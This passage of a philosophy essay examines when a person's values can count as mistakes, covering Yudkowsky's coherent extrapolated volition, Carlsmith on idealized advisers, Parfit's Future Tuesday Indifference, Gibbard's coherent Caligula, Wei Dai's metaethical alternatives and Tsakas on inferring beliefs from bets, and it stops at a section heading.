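Yudkowsky used an account of this kind in 2008 to answer an objection from Chappell. Yudkowsky had argued that when Bob calls an action wrong, whether his claim is true depends on Bob's own morality, which Yudkowsky labelled morality_Bob. Chappell imagined Bob saying "Abortion is wrong" and Sally answering "No it isn't". They plainly disagree, but if Bob's claim is true whenever morality_Bob prohibits abortion, and morality_Bob clearly does prohibit it, there is nothing in the claim for Sally to dispute.

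Yudkowsky replied that Sally has plenty to deny, because Bob can't just look up what his own morality prohibits. He described a person's morality as an "idealized abstract dynamic", a process that would produce verdicts if it ran properly, rather than a list of the verdicts the person currently gives. Someone could know a whole computer program and still be wrong about what it prints, since even a short program can have an enormously long output. Yudkowsky mentioned a machine with only six states that prints more than 10^1439 ones before it stops.

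He gave several ways in which Bob could be wrong about abortion. Bob might falsely believe that fetuses are aware of the outside world. He might be confused about consciousness and so have adopted a bad general rule about who counts as a person. He might think that his Christian upbringing should not influence him, while it still determines which side he takes whenever he weighs the arguments. Or he might believe that the word of God settles moral questions.

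The false belief about awareness affects only Bob's instrumental values, as in the penicillin example, but the confusion about consciousness affects the final values he states. A person can therefore be wrong about her final values without being wrong about any means. The influence of Bob's upbringing is clearly an error by his own standard, since he rejects it. The belief about God is an error only if Yudkowsky is right about religion, and a believer would say he is wrong.

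On this account, two people have different values only if they would still reach different verdicts after learning the facts and hearing the arguments. If Bob and Sally disagree now but would then reach the same verdict, they share a value, and at least one of them is currently wrong about it. Yudkowsky thought that people whose verdicts would still differ are not even disagreeing, just as a machine built to maximise the number of paperclips does not contradict one built to maximise the number of pencils. He considered this an extreme thing to conclude about another human being. Even a psychopath shares a moral frame of reference with the rest of us if, once fully informed, he would take a pill that made him care about people.

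Chappell was not satisfied, and imagined two people so stubborn that no further information would change either one's mind about abortion. They still seem to disagree, but on Yudkowsky's account they are talking past each other. Pointing out that we rarely know in advance that a disagreement is so deep doesn't answer the objection. It gives people a reason to keep arguing as if there were a shared answer, but in Chappell's example nothing the two people could learn would change their minds.

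A reader discussing Yudkowsky's reply, *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, described a case where different outputs seem harmless. Bob cares most about his family and Sally about athletic excellence, but they can agree that he should go to his sister's concert tonight and that she should train. Justice is harder because it concerns how they treat each other. The reader suggested that if neither can persuade the other that a rule is fair, even when both are reasoning at their best, justice doesn't require that rule, and they have to keep looking for one they can both accept.

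### Extrapolating everyone

Four years earlier, Yudkowsky (2004) had applied the same idea to humanity as a whole in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a proposal for what an extremely powerful AI should do. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains "volition" with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but you know the diamond is in box B. His decision is for A but his volition is for B, so handing him A doesn't help him.

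In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an AI acting for humanity would have to predict what people would want if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it does and considered all the arguments. They would also know themselves perfectly and have more self-control or more power to change themselves. The AI would then act on these predicted wants only to the extent that most people's agreed. For instance, nearly everyone might object to an AI that turned them into paperclips, while disagreeing about much else.

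An ideal adviser theory is usually a claim about what makes something valuable. Yudkowsky's proposal is a method for deciding what to build, so it could succeed without being exactly right in every case. He didn't regard it as finished, and joked in its first paragraph that the details should stay current for about a month, until he had an unexpected insight, which then came after two days.

### What reflection corrects

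The philosopher Joe Carlsmith once treated this kind of view as roughly his best guess, and later came to doubt that it could supply an authoritative standard of value. He collected cases that seem to support it:

- Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy. Mischievous aliens built the puppy, and it is a simple robot that feels nothing. If he knew, he would stop caring about it in this way.
- Betty is passionate about a cause. Her feelings really come from a wish to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in with other people. If she knew, she would reject them.
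- Cindy tries to raise people's average welfare. If she learned more about what this principle implies, she would try to raise total welfare instead.

Alfred has a false belief. He wants a conscious animal to be happy, and taking a robot to the park doesn't achieve that. His mistake is about means, like giving penicillin to someone it will harm.

Betty may know everything about the cause she campaigns for, but she doesn't know where her passion for it comes from. Discovering the source matters only because she doesn't want a passion that comes from it. Another person could learn the same thing about herself, not mind, and keep campaigning. By this standard, that person's commitment would not be a mistake.

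Cindy's error, if she makes one, is philosophical. No fact about the world contradicts her principle. She would abandon it because she dislikes its consequences more than she likes the principle, and another philosopher might keep the principle and accept the consequences.

Carlsmith's other cases are also conflicts within a person. Denny is about to buy a grand piano for $10,000. He knows that giving the money to a malaria charity could be expected to save several lives, and he would give it away if he pictured those lives vividly. Harriet has a sadistic desire for a co-worker to suffer, and wishes she didn't. Most of us want Denny to picture the lives and want Harriet's wish to prevail over her sadistic desire, but we have to explain why. Harriet's wish is a desire about another desire, and it is not obvious that this alone should give it more authority.

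Carlsmith suspects that cases like Alfred's account for some of the view's appeal. If people's aims were already clear and consistent, an adviser would only need to correct their beliefs about means. But they aren't, so the improved self has to settle what the aims are. The view also gives no grounds for faulting someone whose aims are cruel but would survive any amount of reflection.

### When the order of learning matters

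If an improved self is to settle a person's aims, it matters whether there is only one. Cindy's case can show how there might be two. Suppose she will eventually learn three things:

- An objection to averages. In a world where everyone lives in agony at a welfare of −100, adding people at −90 raises the average, so her principle counts it as an improvement.
- An objection to totals. Ten billion people at a welfare of 100 have a total of 1,000 billion. Two thousand billion people at a welfare of 1, with lives barely worth living, have a total of 2,000 billion, so someone who maximises the total must prefer the second population.
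- A finding from psychology that people's feelings respond very weakly to large numbers.

If she hears the objection to averages first, she is horrified and switches to totals. She then reads the psychology, and by the time she hears the objection to totals, she trusts her new principle. She blames her reluctance on her poor grasp of large numbers and ends up preferring the larger population.

Suppose she hears the objection to totals first. It convinces her that how well lives go matters more than how many there are. When she hears about the world in agony, she still judges populations by their average but adds a rule that creating a life of agony is never an improvement. The psychology doesn't trouble her, because she thinks her objection to totals was about the quality of the lives. She ends up preferring the smaller population.

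Both Cindys know the same facts and arguments, and a sensible person might take any of the steps that led them to different views. Something like this could happen to real people, since experiments show that the order of moral examples can sway people's judgements. More reflection might lead the two to agree, or it might leave each more settled in her own position.

Someone who holds the view can still say that the original Cindy was mistaken to think that adding people in agony could be an improvement, since both improved versions of her reject that. But the view gives no answer about the two populations, so neither preference is a mistake. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which ranks two options only where a person's choices don't conflict. Carlsmith also allows for partial agreement. His possible improved selves may want very different things, but hardly any would want to torture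 cats or spend their lives eating bricks, so he would be mistaken to want either.

Choosing a single best procedure for reflection may not produce a complete ranking, even if that procedure gives a person full information. Full information seems the obvious choice because it leaves her nothing more to learn about the world. But if she can't work out from facts alone what to want for its own sake, knowing every fact won't be enough for her to settle a conflict between two things she wants.

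A person could reflect using whichever procedure she now prefers. Then she could never be wrong about the procedure, and she might prefer one that protected her from unwelcome facts. She could instead ask which procedure she would choose after reflecting, but that reflection would also need a procedure. Her approval afterwards would be weak evidence that the procedure was good, because a person brainwashed into wanting paperclips might also be grateful for the change.

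Carlsmith illustrates the problem with a novel that contains no false statements or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose you are an altruist and learn that it would convert you too. You may conclude that your concern for others is a mistake if your improved self has read the novel, but not if it hasn't. You could call the novel brainwashing if it would have converted readers whatever its content. But people also become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and few regard that as brainwashing.

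Another proposal is to simulate many versions of a person who each learned things in a different order, and let them vote and trade with one another. This would at least produce decisions, but someone has to choose the voting rule, and the versions might disagree about that too.

Some people conclude that it is still rational to rely on reflection. They argue that if all reasonable procedures lead to the same values, a person who sticks to her present convictions misses out, and if they don't, she loses nothing by following one of them. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that this works only for people who are unsure what they value. Someone with firm convictions may lose something she cares about by following a procedure whose result was partly an accident, so the altruist has good reason not to read the novel.

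### An adviser who is no longer like you

Whether Cindy is right about her reluctance might depend on how she would feel if she could really picture two thousand billion lives. But a mind that could do this would be very different from hers. Rosati, Sobel and others argued in the 1990s that such an improved self may be impossible to construct, or too unlike the actual person to represent her values.

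Sobel's example is a first kiss. To compare all the lives open to you, your improved self would have to know what each of your possible first kisses would be like. After she had experienced a few of them, the rest would no longer feel like first kisses. She could read descriptions of the others, but these would not give her the exact knowledge of the experience that the theory requires. The same difficulty arises for any experience that depends on not having had certain others, such as a life of unquestioning faith.

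Even if one mind could hold all this knowledge, its wants might have little to do with yours. For example, the improved version of a labourer who left school early might have studied mathematics and love proving difficult theorems. That hardly means the labourer would be better off with a book of unsolved problems. Railton's wording avoids this conclusion because the improved version has to say what he would want the actual labourer to want in the labourer's own circumstances, and he knows the labourer would be miserable with the book.

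Carlsmith's version is harder to answer. He imagines his improved self as a galaxy-sized brain that wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. It can't explain why, except by comparing the patterns to happiness and to abstract jazz. The actual Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies, which the brain tells him would be a terrible mistake. It may have seen something precious that he can't see, or its values may have become alien to his. He also asks whether you should consult a fully informed version of your dog before deciding to euthanize the dog. Most people would think that such a creature no longer had authority over the dog's interests, and a galaxy-sized brain may be just as different from the person it came from.

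One could reply that a good adviser would take the actual person's limits into account. If Carlsmith could never come to want the patterns of light for reasons he understood, the giant brain might not want him to want them, and might recommend the puppies. That advice is less strange, but it makes what he should want depend on what anyone could explain to him. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues more generally that the account will have difficulty meeting all of Railton's goals. Railton meant to base what is good for a person on natural facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion.

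A more modest reply is to improve the person less. Carlsmith says he trusts an imaginary ghost of himself, who can travel anywhere and see the effects of everything he does but isn't much cleverer than he is. He can guess what the ghost would think and recognise its concerns as his own. As he gives the ghost more powers, he trusts it less. But a ghost with fewer powers may overlook arguments that would have changed its mind.

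Carlsmith ultimately gives up the idea that any idealised self has the final word. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his own idealised self might be like the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. Carlsmith thinks his friend could reject that self's values. On this view, people can still be wrong about how to get what they already value, and they can consult imaginary advisers, but they have to decide part of what they value.

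### Why improve the wanting at all

In *Ideal Decisions* (2005), Chappell adapts Plato's question about the gods. Is something in my interests because my idealised self would choose it, or would that self choose it because it is already in my interests? Subjectivists, who hold that things are good for a person because that person wants them, have to give the first answer.

The philosopher David Enoch argued in 2005 that subjectivists then have no reason to idealise people's wants. In Sobel's account of the argument, we replace a watch's batteries because there is a correct time and a good watch is more likely to show it. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and we would have no reason to replace them. In the same way, if a person's wants determine what is good for her, it seems pointless to improve them first. But a subjectivist who stays with actual wants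 has to say that the doomed marriage is good for the woman. Enoch suspects that subjectivists improve people's wants so that the theory will give the answers they already believe.

Sobel doubts that anyone would cheat in this way, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want. He thinks the point of the information is instead to match a person's desires to their objects, which doesn't assume that anything is good independently of what people want. For example, a woman who wants to marry her sweetheart because she imagines a happy life with him doesn't want the marriage as it would really be. Once she knows what it would be like, whatever desire remains is for the actual marriage.

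He compares this to finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. A careful experimenter would let the person rinse her mouth between samples and vary their order, so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. The experimenter needs no opinion about which flavour she ought to prefer. Enoch also worries that a good the person doesn't actually want would be alien to her. Sobel replies that people happily ask locals where to eat, although they don't yet want to go to the restaurants the locals will name.

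Sobel's reply works for the marriage and the pineapple, but it justifies less improvement than most of these theories require. It explains why Alfred should know that his puppy is a robot. It may explain why Denny should picture the lives he could save, as long as he pictures the piano just as vividly. But it gives no reason to remove Betty's passion because of its cause, since she may understand that cause accurately. It also gives no reason to favour Harriet's wish over her sadism if she knows exactly what her co-worker's suffering would be like. Here a subjectivist needs some other reason why one part of a person should overrule another. Enoch rejected Sobel's defence even for the cases it was meant to cover, in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

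### Theories of error without an improved self

Because it is so hard to say what an improved self would want, some writers have looked for a standard of error that doesn't depend on one. The narrowest option is to correct false beliefs and leave everything else alone. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives a formula that could do this, although he designed it to help AI systems predict what people value. The value V of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r plus the difference the person believes it makes to other things she cares about:

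V(o) = r(o) + sum of Impact(o, x) over each other outcome x

Impact is the expected value with respect to x if o happens, minus the expected value with respect to x if o doesn't. Suppose a man gives smoking an intrinsic value of 2 and serious illness a value of −100. He believes that smoking raises his chance of illness from 10 to 11 per cent. He therefore expects an impact of −1, so smoking is worth 2 − 1 = 1 to him, and he smokes. If smoking actually raises the chance to 30 per cent, the impact is −20 and smoking is worth 2 − 20 = −18 by his own weights.

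The calculation doesn't require a galaxy-sized brain, and the order in which the smoker learns things doesn't affect it. But it leaves intrinsic values unchanged, so we can't use it to find an error in what Betty, Cindy or Harriet wants for its own sake. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open whether an AI should help the smoker get what he wants or what he would want if his beliefs were accurate.

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* makes a more ambitious proposal, which is to replace coherent extrapolated volition with biology. It objects that nobody knows whether the extrapolation would converge, or whether it would have only one result. It instead defines human values as the evolved adaptations that shape which outcomes people prefer, including a liking for flowers and seashores and a sense of fairness. These adaptations produce only a partial ranking of outcomes, which many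 different utility functions would fit. On this account, a disposition is likely to lead to mistakes when people use it in conditions unlike those in which it evolved. For example, a taste for sugar can lead to diabetes now that supermarkets make sugar easy to get.

An advantage of the theory is that scientists can study where a disposition came from without predicting anyone's perfected opinions. The author admits that the field is immature and that many of its explanations are plausible but untested. But better evidence would not remove Goetz's problem with evolutionary tests, because sex with contraception also satisfies an old desire in new conditions. A commenter added that evolved values conflict and include loyalty to one's own tribe, while concern for all of humanity is late and unusual. The author answered that the definition covers only what nearly everyone shares.

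The evolutionary standard can count a value as a mistake even when a person would keep it on reflection. The post argues that moral concern for AI systems is an error, because such concern evolved for dealing with other evolved creatures, and that a society that gave AI systems rights would endanger itself. Someone could fully accept the evolutionary explanation and still care about an AI system's welfare, just as people who understand why parental love evolved go on loving their adopted children.

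The proposal also relies partly on reflection. The author imagines an AI deciding whether to respect people's taste for sugar, the tastes they would have if they had evolved for modern life, or some compromise. The author concedes that evolutionary psychology doesn't really answer this question. When the harm is serious and has no easy fix, the author would have the AI work out with people what they would say if they knew more and had thought for longer, though perhaps only up to a point.

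## The view that a final value can itself be a mistake

The standard of an improved self implies that a cruel person whose aims would survive any amount of reflection is not mistaken. Some philosophers find this hard to accept. They think some things are worth wanting and others aren't, so someone could know all the relevant facts, reason perfectly, have consistent preferences and still want the wrong things. Many of them are moral realists, who hold that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants.

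David Hume took the opposite view in the eighteenth century. He claimed that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the end of the world to a scratch on your finger. He allowed that a desire can be unreasonable when it rests on a false belief. If penicillin caused pneumonia, wanting to give it to your sister to help her would be unreasonable in this sense. But on Hume's view, it could not be unreasonable to want her to live, or to die, for its own sake.

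### Parfit's answer to Hume

Hume thought that reason deals only with beliefs, which can be true or false. A desire can't be false, so he could criticize one only for resting on a false belief. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, replied that people also have reasons for acting, and that these are usually features of what they want. You read a book because it is witty, and you help a stranger because she needs help. A desire for something with no feature worth wanting gives you no reason to act on it. Parfit calls such a desire irrational, using the word broadly for anything open to rational criticism.

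He imagines someone who wants to be in great pain at some future time. This person knows that he won't enjoy the pain, that it won't ease any guilt, and that he will desperately want it to stop. The person has no false belief to correct, but most of us would think something is wrong with his desire.

Someone who defines mistakes by reflection could answer that nobody would keep this desire after thinking clearly about the facts. Parfit asks whether that is a definition or a prediction. If "thinking clearly" means, in part, not having such desires, we have to decide which desires are irrational before we can apply the definition. If it is a prediction, it is hard to know whether it is true. Even if it is, Parfit thinks a complete theory of rationality should condemn the desire itself instead of hoping that clear thinkers will never have it.

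### Future Tuesday Indifference

Parfit's best-known example is a man who cares about his pleasures and pains as other people do, except that he doesn't mind agony if it will fall on a future Tuesday. He would rather have an agonising operation next Tuesday than a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt just as much on a Tuesday, and he can't give a reason why it matters less then. The example is useful because his preference harms nobody else, so we can ask whether he is mistaken without having to judge him morally.

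In Parfit's version, the man minds pain as usual once Tuesday arrives. On Monday he books the agonising operation, and just after midnight he would pay to postpone it. In a 2009 paper defending Future Tuesday Indifference, the philosopher Sharon Street pointed out that his earlier and later selves are in conflict. He is like a present-biased person who plans a task and then refuses to do it. We can criticise him for that conflict without claiming that any final value is a mistake.

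The conflict disappears if he is also indifferent to Tuesday's pain on the Tuesday itself. His utility function might assign −100 to agony on other days, 0 to agony on a Tuesday, and −10 to mild pain on a Wednesday. He then prefers the Tuesday operation before, during and after it, and he can satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so if he is still making a mistake, it is not incoherence.

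Street argued that once we picture this man in detail, we are no longer certain that he is mistaken. On Tuesdays he feels the pain but stays calm, perhaps like a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the heat of burning coals. He may not really be suffering, and if he isn't, it makes sense for him to schedule his operations for Tuesdays.

Chappell objects in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that Street has changed the example. If her man were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. So he may care about how much he suffers rather than about the date. To isolate the date, Chappell imagines a machine that can produce any experience. The man must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday, which the machine would produce by convincing him it was Wednesday if necessary, and moderate suffering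 on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, but Chappell thinks he is as irrational as ever if he chooses Tuesday.

Chappell is right that the calm man doesn't show that genuine Tuesday indifference is reasonable. But a man who chose the machine on Tuesday could still defend his choice. He would beg for the suffering to stop only because he falsely believed it was Wednesday, and he would have no regrets when he learned the truth. We could apply the symmetry rule and reply that the day of the week is irrelevant to how bad pain is, but he would say it is relevant to him. To call him mistaken, we have to claim that some things are irrelevant whatever a person thinks, and Street denies this.

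### An ideally coherent Caligula

A coherent person who wants to hurt others is more troubling. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor, whose aim is to make other people suffer. He knows the facts, reasons without error and has no wish that conflicts with his cruelty.

Street holds that a person's reasons depend on what follows from their own values, so she has to accept that this Caligula has reason to torture people. Her reply to the Tuesday case also helps her here. A real tyrant has friends, fears and doubts, and it is easy to believe that he would give up some of his cruelty if he thought harder. A perfectly coherent Caligula would be much stranger than any real tyrant, so our intuitions about tyrants may be a poor guide to him. Street can also condemn him and support locking him up, but she can't say that he has made a mistake.

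Gibbard can call a final value mistaken, although he doesn't think moral judgements describe facts. He is an expressivist who holds that a judgement about what someone should do expresses a plan for what to do in that person's situation. Kurth, in *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, explains that this allows a plan to make sense but be incorrect, such as one you made because you trusted a bad adviser. Steve Daskal has argued that Gibbard's account of such mistakes has significant limits, and Kurth tries to improve it. On Gibbard's view, if you plan not to torture anyone even in Caligula's position and with his desires, you can call his aim mistaken. But Caligula can make the opposite plan and call you mistaken in the same sense. An outsider trying to tell Caligula's values from his errors would still need to know whose plans to use.

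If there are facts about what is worth valuing, Caligula can both have "a different utility function" and be "making a philosophical error", because the first phrase describes what he pursues and the second evaluates it. If there are no such facts, his values are just different, as long as they are coherent. Similarly, someone might know that a secret punishment would reform and deter nobody, and still want it after any amount of reflection. A realist can say that she is wrong to want it. Without such facts, we can say only that she wants something other people don't, unless we use "wrong" in something like Gibbard's sense.

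This makes an adviser's work harder. If Caligula is mistaken, the adviser couldn't discover it from Caligula's choices, brain or reflection, and would have to work out what is worth wanting. The adviser might get that wrong too, even if the adviser's own values are coherent.

### Facts about rationality without facts about values

It is possible to believe that there are facts about how to be rational but no facts about what to want. Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor who is unsure which view is right, lists several such positions among the six he finds plausible in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*. They have different consequences for a person who is informed and coherent:

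| Alternative | Could this person's final values be mistaken? |
|---|---|
| 1. There are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings come to share the right preferences | Yes |
| 2. There are such facts, but they motivate only part of each mind, so people end up with some shared values and some of their own | Yes |
| 3. There are no such facts, but there are facts about how to turn emotions, drives and conflicting wishes into preferences | Yes, if the person did this in the wrong way |
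| 4. There are no facts of either kind, but each person's reflection leads to a single result | Only until the person has finished reflecting |
| 5. There are no facts of either kind, and a person's reflection could end in many places, but there are still facts about rationality | No |
| 6. There are no facts even about what is rational | No, and no fact makes incoherence a mistake either |

The fifth alternative fits Cindy, whose view of population ethics depended on the order in which she heard the arguments. Wei Dai suggests that even a cup of coffee beforehand might change the result.

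The third and fifth differ in what they imply about the traveller whose preferences among three cities run in a circle. The fifth implies that she is irrational, but that no fact determines which preference she should give up. The third implies that there is a right way to repair her preferences, and that she might choose a wrong one. Wei Dai told a reader that someone who reflected in the wrong way could end up with wrong values, or "wrong values for them", even if their reflection reached a stable result. The reader asked how the values themselves could be wrong, and not just the way of reaching them, if there are no facts about which values are wrong.

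Wei Dai argues for the third alternative on the grounds that it would be strange if there were facts about what is rational but none about how to become rational. This is suggestive, but the money pump may be a case where exactly this happens, since it doesn't show the traveller which preference to change.

Wei Dai used the third alternative again in a discussion of *Pausing AI is the best answer to post-alignment problems*. The post lists moral error among the dangers that would remain even if people could build superintelligent AI that did what they intended. A commenter had suggested that if moral realism is true, such an AI would avoid moral errors because it would be so good at inference. Wei Dai replied that people who reject realism also have to worry about moral errors, and that an AI could be superhuman at other things but bad at philosophy.

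Another participant replied with a view closer to the fifth alternative: there might be facts about what is rational, but none about which utility function to have. A superintelligence might still recommend one to you, but it would have preferences about what you did next. Its recommendation could therefore depend on its own utility function, which would make it an unreliable guide to what you should want.

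### What philosophers believe

Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62 per cent of those who answered the question about moral realism accepted or leaned towards it, and 26 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral anti-realism.

These figures don't show how many respondents think a coherent, informed person can want the wrong things. When the survey offered more detailed options, 32 per cent favoured naturalist realism, which takes moral facts to be natural facts. But that category includes views like Railton's, which defines a person's good by what an improved version of that person would want. A question about well-being comes closer to measuring this. Fifty-three per cent favoured objective list theories, on which some things are good for a person whether or not that person wants them, and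 19 per cent favoured desire satisfaction theories.

A majority of philosophers can be wrong, and respondents may also have understood the questions differently. In a forum discussion of the claim *I think there's enormous variation in what people mean by "moral realism"*, one participant reported considerable evidence that lay people interpret metaethical questions in different ways. The participant was confident that philosophers do too, but doubted that their interpretations differ as radically.

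### What disagreement shows

Some anti-realists argue that if there were moral facts, people would not disagree so much and for so long. John Mackie, who made the best-known argument of this kind, admitted that disagreement alone doesn't prove there are no facts, since scientists disagree too. But he thought scientific disagreement was different because it results from inadequate evidence.

Realists are troubled most by what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls radical disagreements, which would persist even in the best conditions people could hope for. They explain many actual disputes by pointing out that some people have false beliefs about the facts and others resist a moral view because it would condemn what they want to do. Parfit added that people have done moral philosophy without religious constraints for only a short time, so it is too early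 to give up hope of agreement.

Nobody has shown how much moral disagreement would remain in ideal conditions. One disagreement that might remain concerns violence. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett found that some kinds of violence were more common among white people in the American South than in the North. They attributed this to a culture of honour that permits harsh responses to small insults. Many settlers in the South were descended from herders, who could deter cattle thieves with a reputation for violent retaliation. John Doris and colleagues tentatively argued that this difference in values might persist in ideal conditions, because ignorance of the facts doesn't plausibly explain it. The evidence doesn't show what either group would believe after trying to make its moral views systematic and consistent.

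Even a proven case of radical disagreement would leave the main question open. A realist would say at least one side was mistaken about what matters, while Street could say the two sides simply had different values. Evidence of agreement would not settle it either, since people might agree only because they evolved to have similar desires.

### Explaining how the other side went wrong

Realists also have to explain why they should trust their own side of a disagreement. Smyth argues in *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error* that anyone who claims moral knowledge, and admits that many people have believed the opposite, must provide a theory of error. Such a theory explains how those people went wrong and how the person claiming knowledge went right.

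He imagines Suzy, who looks at a stick in an aquarium and believes it is bent. She trusts her belief because human eyesight is reliable. If 1,000 people with normal sight agree with her and one doesn't, she has little reason to doubt it. If she then finds 10,000 who think the stick is straight, she can't explain why she is right by citing eyesight, because they used theirs too. She needs to identify a difference between herself and them that makes her more likely to be right.

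Smyth thinks that moral realists are in a similar position when they consider slavery. Some say that societies with false moral beliefs tend to be unstable and give way to better ones, but slavery and other brutal practices lasted for thousands of years. Others say that people discover moral truths by reasoning, but the people who accepted slavery could reason too. Street doesn't have to explain how anyone detects moral facts that are independent of our attitudes. But her view may commit her to saying that many defenders of slavery were as reliable about morality as we are, which she tries to avoid.

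Smyth's demand doesn't show that there are no moral facts, or that people on both sides are equally right. It has little force against someone who criticises a single Caligula, since one dissenter is no threat to Suzy, but it matters much more when large numbers of people disagree. In the PhilPapers survey, 56 per cent of philosophers said one should not push a man off a bridge to save five people, and 22 per cent said one should. Someone in the smaller group might claim that emotion misled the majority. That would be a difference between the two groups, but it would explain the majority's error only if emotion makes moral judgement less reliable, and philosophers disagree about whether it does.

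## First test: does the preference depend on a false belief?

A preference is a mistake if someone holds it only because of a false belief, as when a person smokes because they misjudge the risk of illness. Even Hume allowed this, and philosophers who disagree about Caligula can still agree about the smoker. The test is narrow because it covers only preferences that would disappear if the person learned the truth.

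Suppose Hugo and Iris both refuse a treatment. It would certainly bring each of them a benefit worth 3, but it might also cause a harm. Refusing is worth 0, and the value of accepting is:

Expected utility = 3 + (chance of harm × utility of harm)

Hugo thinks the harm has an even chance of happening but would be fairly mild. Iris thinks it is very unlikely but would be dreadful. Their doctor then tells them the chance is 0.01, and both believe her.

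| | Chance he or she believed | Utility of the harm | Accepting, before | Accepting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo | 0.5 | −10 | 3 − 5 = −2 | 3 − 0.1 = +2.9 |
| Iris | 0.005 | −1,000 | 3 − 5 = −2 | 3 − 10 = −7 |

Hugo and Iris had made the same choice, but only Hugo changes his mind, because his choice came from a factual error and hers from a different value.

Iris also had a false belief. She thought the harm was half as likely as it is. But she didn't refuse because of that error, and learning the truth made her refusal firmer. So finding a false belief related to a preference isn't enough, and we also have to ask what would happen to the preference without that belief.

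The test doesn't show whether −1,000 is a sensible number. If the harm is permanent baldness, many people would say Iris is overreacting. The doctor could apply the test again by asking why baldness would be so bad. Perhaps Iris wrongly expects her friends to avoid her. If she knows exactly what her life would be like and still rates baldness at −1,000, she has no false belief left to correct.

### Why choices do not reveal beliefs

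To apply the test to Hugo and Iris, the doctor had to know what they believed. She could ask them, but economists have traditionally inferred beliefs from bets. Someone who will pay up to 25 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains supposedly thinks the chance of rain is 25 per cent.

This inference assumes that a dollar is worth as much to the person when it rains as when it is sunny. When that is false, economists call her utility state-dependent. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed by a serious illness. She thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of recovering within a year. She would get more out of extra money if he recovered, because they could spend it together.

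Suppose a dollar is worth 3 units of utility to her if he recovers and 1 if he doesn't. In her bets, recovery has a weight of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and the other outcome 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. She will pay up to 25 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if he recovers. At that price she gains 75 cents if he recovers and loses 25 if he doesn't, and 0.3 × 75 equals 0.9 × 25. Another woman who thinks the chance is 25 per cent, and values a dollar equally either way, will pay the same.

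The general reason is that only the product of probability and utility affects a choice. For a state s and a prize x, and any positive number k:

p(s) × u(s, x) = [k × p(s)] × [u(s, x) ÷ k]

We can pick a different k for each state, as long as the new probabilities still add up to 1. If k is 2.5 for the husband's recovery and 5/6 for the other outcome, the wife's probabilities become 0.25 and 0.75 and a dollar is worth 1.2 to her in both states, but she still makes the same choices between bets.

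Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made the same point with currencies in 1990. Suppose a dollar will buy either 100 or 150 yen next year, and a trader's bets in dollars treat the two rates as equally likely. Her bets in yen will then look as if she gives the 100-yen rate a 60 per cent chance, because each yen is worth more dollars at that rate. An observer has to decide which currency has a constant value for her before inferring her beliefs from her bets. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, also accept that many different probabilities can represent the same preferences, and look for an economic reason to single out one of them.

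Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerned people who might be irrational. This ambiguity remains even if the observer knows that the person is perfectly rational.

Giving the wife more evidence doesn't remove it either. Suppose a scan gives a result that is three times as likely if her husband is going to recover. Her odds on recovery rise from 1:9 to 1:3, and she will now pay 50 cents for the ticket. The other woman's odds rise from 1:3 to 1:1, so she will also pay 50 cents. The doctor learned more from Hugo and Iris because they adopted the probability she gave them. She could then infer from Iris's refusal at 0.01 that Iris rated the harm below −300. If patients treat the doctor's figure as only another piece of evidence, she can infer much less from their choices.

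The belief test depends on what the person actually believes, so it matters which of the equivalent descriptions is right. Much other research also depends on people's actual beliefs. For example, an economist may ask Democrats and Republicans who will win an election to find out whether their hopes distort their forecasts. If each side bets on its own candidate, they may be too hopeful, or they may value money more when their candidate wins. According to Tsakas, some theorists think the choice of description doesn't matter because all of them predict the same bets, which is fine if prediction is the only aim.

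His solution is to ask about something the person has no stake in. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial, and his wife knows only that he has an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he got, so she can bet on that without her feelings about his health affecting her bets. Her bets might show that she would put the chance that he took the placebo at 10 per cent if he recovers and 90 per cent if he doesn't. These figures fit the even chance of a placebo only if she gives recovery a 50 per cent chance overall. Her chance of recovery on the placebo is therefore 0.1 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 10 per cent, which is what she believed before the trial.

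The same method works with a prediction from a doctor who may be a charlatan, so it rarely needs a real trial. It still assumes that the wife has no stake in the placebo once her husband's health is settled, and bets can't test that assumption. Tsakas acknowledges this, but argues that an assumption chosen to suit the case is easier to defend than one economists make in every case. The method also assumes that she updates her beliefs correctly, though he thinks researchers could adjust for updating errors if they measured them separately.

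### When a program mistakes a belief for a value

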